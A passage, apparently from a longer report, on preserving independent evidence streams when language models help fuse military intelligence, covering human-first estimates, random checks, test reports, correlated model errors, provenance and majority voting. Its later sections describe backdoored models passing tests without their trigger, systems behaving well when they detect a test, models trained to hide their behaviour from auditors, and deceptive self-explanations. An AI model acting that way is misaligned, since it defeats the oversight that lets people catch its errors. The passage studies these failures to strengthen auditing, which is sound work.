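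First reading turns raw material into usable text or labels, as when a linguist translates a telephone call or an interpreter marks a vehicle on a photograph. To keep the streams separate at this stage, each goes to a different person or program that doesn't see the others' results. These people or programs can still share a dictionary, a training course or an expectation about what the enemy will do next.

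During assessment, separate analysts judge what each stream shows before they compare conclusions. But if the same model has translated "generator" as "launcher" for all of them, they will reach the same wrong answer even if they work independently. They may also share a preconception, as the American estimators did about Cuba in September 1962.

At delivery, the commander receives the separate judgements and any disagreements between them instead of one merged paragraph. He can see a disagreement only if every earlier stage has preserved it.

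Each stage works from the previous stage's output, so separating streams at delivery can't undo mixing at first reading unless someone goes back to the originals. Separation is therefore most valuable at first reading, but it also takes the most resources there because that stage handles the most material. Most of the following measures are meant to recover some of that separation with fewer resources.

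### Recording a human estimate first

An analyst can write down an estimate before looking at the machine's. This gives the service one opinion that the machine did not influence, and over time the service can see how often the two estimates differ and in which direction.

The service has to keep a person's first estimate, because people revise it after seeing an AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathology experts moved from their own judgement towards an AI's. On average they went about halfway, and they relied on the AI more under time pressure. An expert who first estimated 40 and moved halfway towards the AI's 60 would end up at 50, and a service that kept only the 50 would overstate how closely the two had agreed. In a small analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people whose answers to puzzles differed from an AI's switched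 to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% when they were most confident.

In a stricter version, tested in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI decide independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, even with explanations, except when the people were no better than chance. People who received advice were bad at telling when it was right, and they generally used it too little.

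A randomised trial with doctors, *From Tool to Teammate*, found no such advantage for forming an opinion first. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first scored about nine points higher. But the AI alone scored 87%, against 75% for doctors without it, so following it carried little risk. The trial doesn't show what happens when an AI errs repeatedly in one direction.

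Experience seems to help people resist a machine's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 when it had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers called 19 unremarkable in both cases. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people sampled from the US Military Academy were less inclined than the general public to defer to a faulty AI. The researchers credit training, but warn that bad decisions by senior officers about how to use such systems could still cause harm.

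Separation can also fail when a person sees the machine's output before making a judgement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a programme in which the radiologists' worklist showed the AI's verdict before they opened the scan. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the scans it had marked "normal", then switched to another program for the rest. The researchers learned of this only while collecting data, and had to change their analysis. Likewise, a Maven user who sees a yellow box before writing his estimate is not judging independently of the software.

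Independent reading also takes time. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 38% more cases needed a further decision in a trial that replaced one of two radiologists with an AI.

### Random samples of raw material

A person who checks the original call or photograph can catch an error the machine made when first processing it. The service should choose some of the items for review at random, so that neither the machine nor its users decide what gets checked.

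If twelve people each read 500 pages a day, together they would cover 6,000 pages, a thousandth of what Maven handles daily. If 1% of those pages contain a misreading, they would find up to 60 a day, or 420 a week. That is enough to sort the errors by kind and notice that most of them turn a vague word into "launcher". The 50 spot checks imagined earlier would probably have found at most one error.

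A random sample is unlikely to include any particular document, however. The electrician's message about his new generator would have a one in a thousand chance of being in it, so the service also needs to check the originals behind its most important judgements. If the model misreads half of the reports that contain the ambiguous word, checking five of those reports gives a 97% chance of finding at least one error. The service should also check some items that the system ranked too low for anyone to see.

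The readers need to know the original language and should not see the machine's version first. They can also miss errors because errors are rare, and people tend to overlook what they seldom encounter.

### Test reports with known answers

Airports have the same difficulty with bombs. Many project stored pictures of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage, which gives screeners more to find and feedback on their performance, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains.

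Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with 102 students who looked for a letter T among L-like shapes. Only one screen in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 test screens with known answers and gave feedback after each, the students missed fewer of the real Ts without raising many more false alarms. In a later experiment, where students looked for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the test screens. Eye tracking suggested that the test screens guided people towards familiar features but did not make them search more thoroughly. By analogy, test reports about missile launchers would mostly help staff find mistakes about missile launchers.

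The service can use test reports to measure this fault in software. Suppose it writes 40 reports that use *ustanovka*, 20 about launchers and 20 about generators. A model biased towards "launcher" might get all the launchers right and half the generators wrong, for an accuracy of 75%. An unbiased model that misread a quarter of each kind would have the same accuracy, so the service has to count the errors in each direction.

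Such tests catch only the mistakes that somebody anticipated. A model that an adversary has trained to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase will pass every test that lacks the phrase. A system with aims of its own might behave well whenever it could tell a test from real traffic. The test reports therefore have to look real, which makes it important to remove them afterwards so that nobody relies on them. Colin Powell used the Iraqi fabricator's report, which the DIA had never withdrawn.

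### Models from different developers

A service can also give the same material to models from several companies and compare the results. Large models tend to make similar mistakes, so this provides fewer independent opinions than it seems to.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a standard formula for how much correlated errors reduce the value of multiple sources. If k sources are equally accurate and their errors have correlation ρ, they are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent sources. The correlation is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models on 568 questions whose answers were already known and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models were worth about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more similar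 models could not raise that above 1.3.

That is probably too pessimistic. Even two good, independent forecasters miss in the same direction when something unlikely happens, which raises the correlation. Spiro's models were also old by 2026. But a different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

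Using one model to check another has a related weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging less accurate models overrated them, because it marked their answers as correct when they shared its mistakes. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that they have read a word correctly, but if they disagree, someone should check the original.

Different models also need to read different evidence. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which several AI agents read the same feed and accepted a rumour more than half the time. Neither a majority vote nor a judge with access to the original material brought that rate below half.

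### Records of where each report came from

A service can avoid counting one informant several times by attaching to every report a list of the raw items behind it and having every summary inherit the lists of the reports it used. The system could then avoid mistaking a summary it stored last week for a new source, because the summary's list would show the same items. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) warns that a report's label usually names its author but rarely its sources.

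Language models don't reliably make this correction themselves. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave models false claims about invented people. One small model, phi4, accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. When a note said that all three were reprints of one story, phi4 still accepted 82%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, accepted none.

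Removing the copies before the model saw them worked better. In a test with 15,084 real news articles, phi4's acceptance of copied lies fell from about 60% to 9%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. But a program that compares wording found none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. A check based on names and other specific details caught most machine rewrites, but only 17% of ordinary news stories that shared a source. It might well have missed JOSEPHINE's reports, which embellished the Fortitude story.

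A model may identify that two reports share a source and still count both. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 two publications from one medical trial. It identified the connection every time they asked directly, but when it weighed the evidence in a separate task, it gave the second publication extra credit every time. In later tests, an instruction to group publications by study reduced this double counting from four times in five to none. The test was small, with five attempts at each problem.

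Telling a model to count every source once can make it less accurate. Shao and colleagues set up problems in which two sources each made three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact. When the errors in one source's reports were independent, three agreeing reports from that source were equivalent to three independent reports. As the errors became more dependent, the three reports were equivalent to 1.7, then 1.3, and finally 1, when they were effectively copies. Counting each source once is exactly right only in the last case. Two strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were almost perfectly accurate without the instruction and less accurate when they followed it. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 5.5, tended to overcount, and the instruction helped it when the dependence was strong.

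These models had been told exactly how reliable and how dependent the reports were. When the researchers described the dependence in words instead, Opus and Sol matched the exact answer in fewer than half of 998 problems. An intelligence service would have at most a verbal description of the dependence. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026) mentions a cautious default from fusion theory that repeating a report should add nothing until someone has shown that the sources are independent.

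Origin records show only the known links between sources. Even a perfectly kept German register would have listed GARBO and BRUTUS as separate agents, because the Germans did not know that British intelligence controlled both.

### How many sources can outvote a false one

Engineers who protect machinery against tampered sensors use a majority rule. If up to f sources may be false, the system needs at least 2f + 1 sources in total.

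Suppose five gauges measure the same pressure and up to two may be false. At least three are accurate and will agree, and any three that agree include an accurate one, so their shared value is correct. With only four gauges, two accurate ones might read 50 and two false ones 70, with no way to tell which pair is right. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) describes a program that searches for a group of sensors with consistent readings. *Robust State Estimation against Sparse Integrity Attacks* (2016) proves that a central estimate stops being reliable once the false sensors outnumber the rest.

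The rule depends on counting f correctly. *Fully Distributed Resilient State Estimation based on Distributed Median Solver* (2020) groups sensors into banks and requires more than half of the banks to be uncorrupted, since one attack can corrupt a whole bank. Streams read by the same language model also form a bank, because one attack on the model can corrupt its reading of all of them.

A majority vote among seven streams should give the right answer even if three of them are false. But if one model reads four of the streams and misreads the same word in each, that one fault produces four false votes and the majority is wrong. If the same model reads all seven, all seven can be wrong together. Adding sensors doesn't help when every new stream passes through the same model.

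So f must be the largest number of streams that the expected faults could corrupt, including faults in the processors. Suppose a service has nine streams and gives three to each of three models. One bad model would corrupt three streams, and a deceived agent on another stream would make four. Nine is exactly 2 × 4 + 1, so the service could survive both. But if the three models learned the same mistake from similar training text, they would count as one processor, and that mistake could corrupt all nine streams.

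The rule also depends on the sources measuring the same thing, as gauges on one pipe do. A satellite that cannot see inside a building should not be counted in a vote on what is inside. Voting discards minority reports, which may be the best evidence. In Irving's account of the V-1s, the radio bearings were right and the agents' reports were wrong.

### Different kinds of evidence about the system itself

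The same reasoning applies to checking a fusion system for a hidden objective. In Anthropic's 2025 blind audit, the three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data found its hidden objective, and the team that could only question it did not.

This only weakly supports the idea that different kinds of evidence help, because it involved one model and four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the fourth team. The result also doesn't show whether access to the model's internal workings or to its training data mattered more.

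*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. Tools for inspecting the models' internals raised its success rate from about 40% to 47% on one group of easier models but did little for the others, and one of these tools lowered the rate overall. With the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, the investigator succeeded 58% of the time.

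So a new kind of evidence is useful only if the investigator can interpret it. The investigator in this test lacked the training data that the successful teams in 2025 had, which may partly explain the different results. A service auditing its fusion system would have a better chance with the original reports, the training records and the model's internals than with only a user's access.

The system's own explanation can't replace any of these, because it isn't an independent stream. If an analyst asks why the system thinks there are launchers at the depot, it will probably cite the two translations in which it chose that word. The explanation comes from the same model as the conclusion, so one fault can produce both. A deliberately deceptive system could also write a false explanation. In *AuditBench*, many models readily admitted their hidden behaviour at first, but rarely did so after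 the researchers trained them to resist confessing. An explanation can still be useful if it lists reports that the analyst can look up, because the analyst can then check the originals and doesn't have to trust the system's description of how it weighed them.

### The case for letting one system read everything

The strongest official argument against separation comes from the 9/11 Commission. In *How to Do It?*, its report's chapter on reorganising the government, the commission argued that no single part of the intelligence community held all the relevant information. In January 2000 the National Security Agency had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers. Other officials could have obtained it, but nobody asked. The commission criticised the "need to know" rule because it works only if someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of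 information.

The commission also thought separation wasted staff. Several agencies were running their own terrorism analysis centres, and there were too few experienced analysts and linguists for them all. Language models have since strengthened its argument. Software can search every agency's files for a name without waiting for someone to ask, and it can translate material that no available linguist would reach. In 1998 the United States had photographs of bulldozers at Pokhran that nobody examined in time. Separate checks also take time, and the confirmation rule of 1962 may have delayed the discovery of the missiles in Cuba by up to 11 days.

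But the commission argued mainly for sharing, and a service can share raw reports without giving them all to one reader. The commission proposed a network in which each agency kept its own database and people in other agencies could search it. A service could similarly divide the reports among several models, and let analysts see everything once they had recorded their separate readings. The commission also acknowledged that its proposed counterterrorism centre might "concentrate too much power in one place". Its concern was authority over other agencies, but a single reader also creates the problem of errors that spread through all of them.

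One of its proposals would make double counting harder to detect. To let more people read a report, it recommended separating the information from its sources and methods when the report was first written. Readers could ask for more detail, and the network would record their requests. But a reader who saw two reports with the sources removed might not think to ask whether both came from one man, just as nobody had thought to ask about al Hazmi. A possible compromise is to give every source a code that hides his identity but stays the same across reports. The code would have shown readers that nearly all the reports on Iraqi germ trucks came from one man.

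Separation also fails if nobody compares the results, as happened in Germany in 1944. Heuer's counterdeception staff could compare them if it read the originals instead of the machine's summaries.

How separate a service can keep its streams depends on how long it can wait. In Kosovo, intelligence about vehicles went stale within hours, and an officer tracking a mobile launcher may have to act on the fused picture. Buildings don't move, so there is more time to check them. The school at Minab had been outside the military compound for years, and a person could have compared its entry with recent photographs before anyone put it on a target list.
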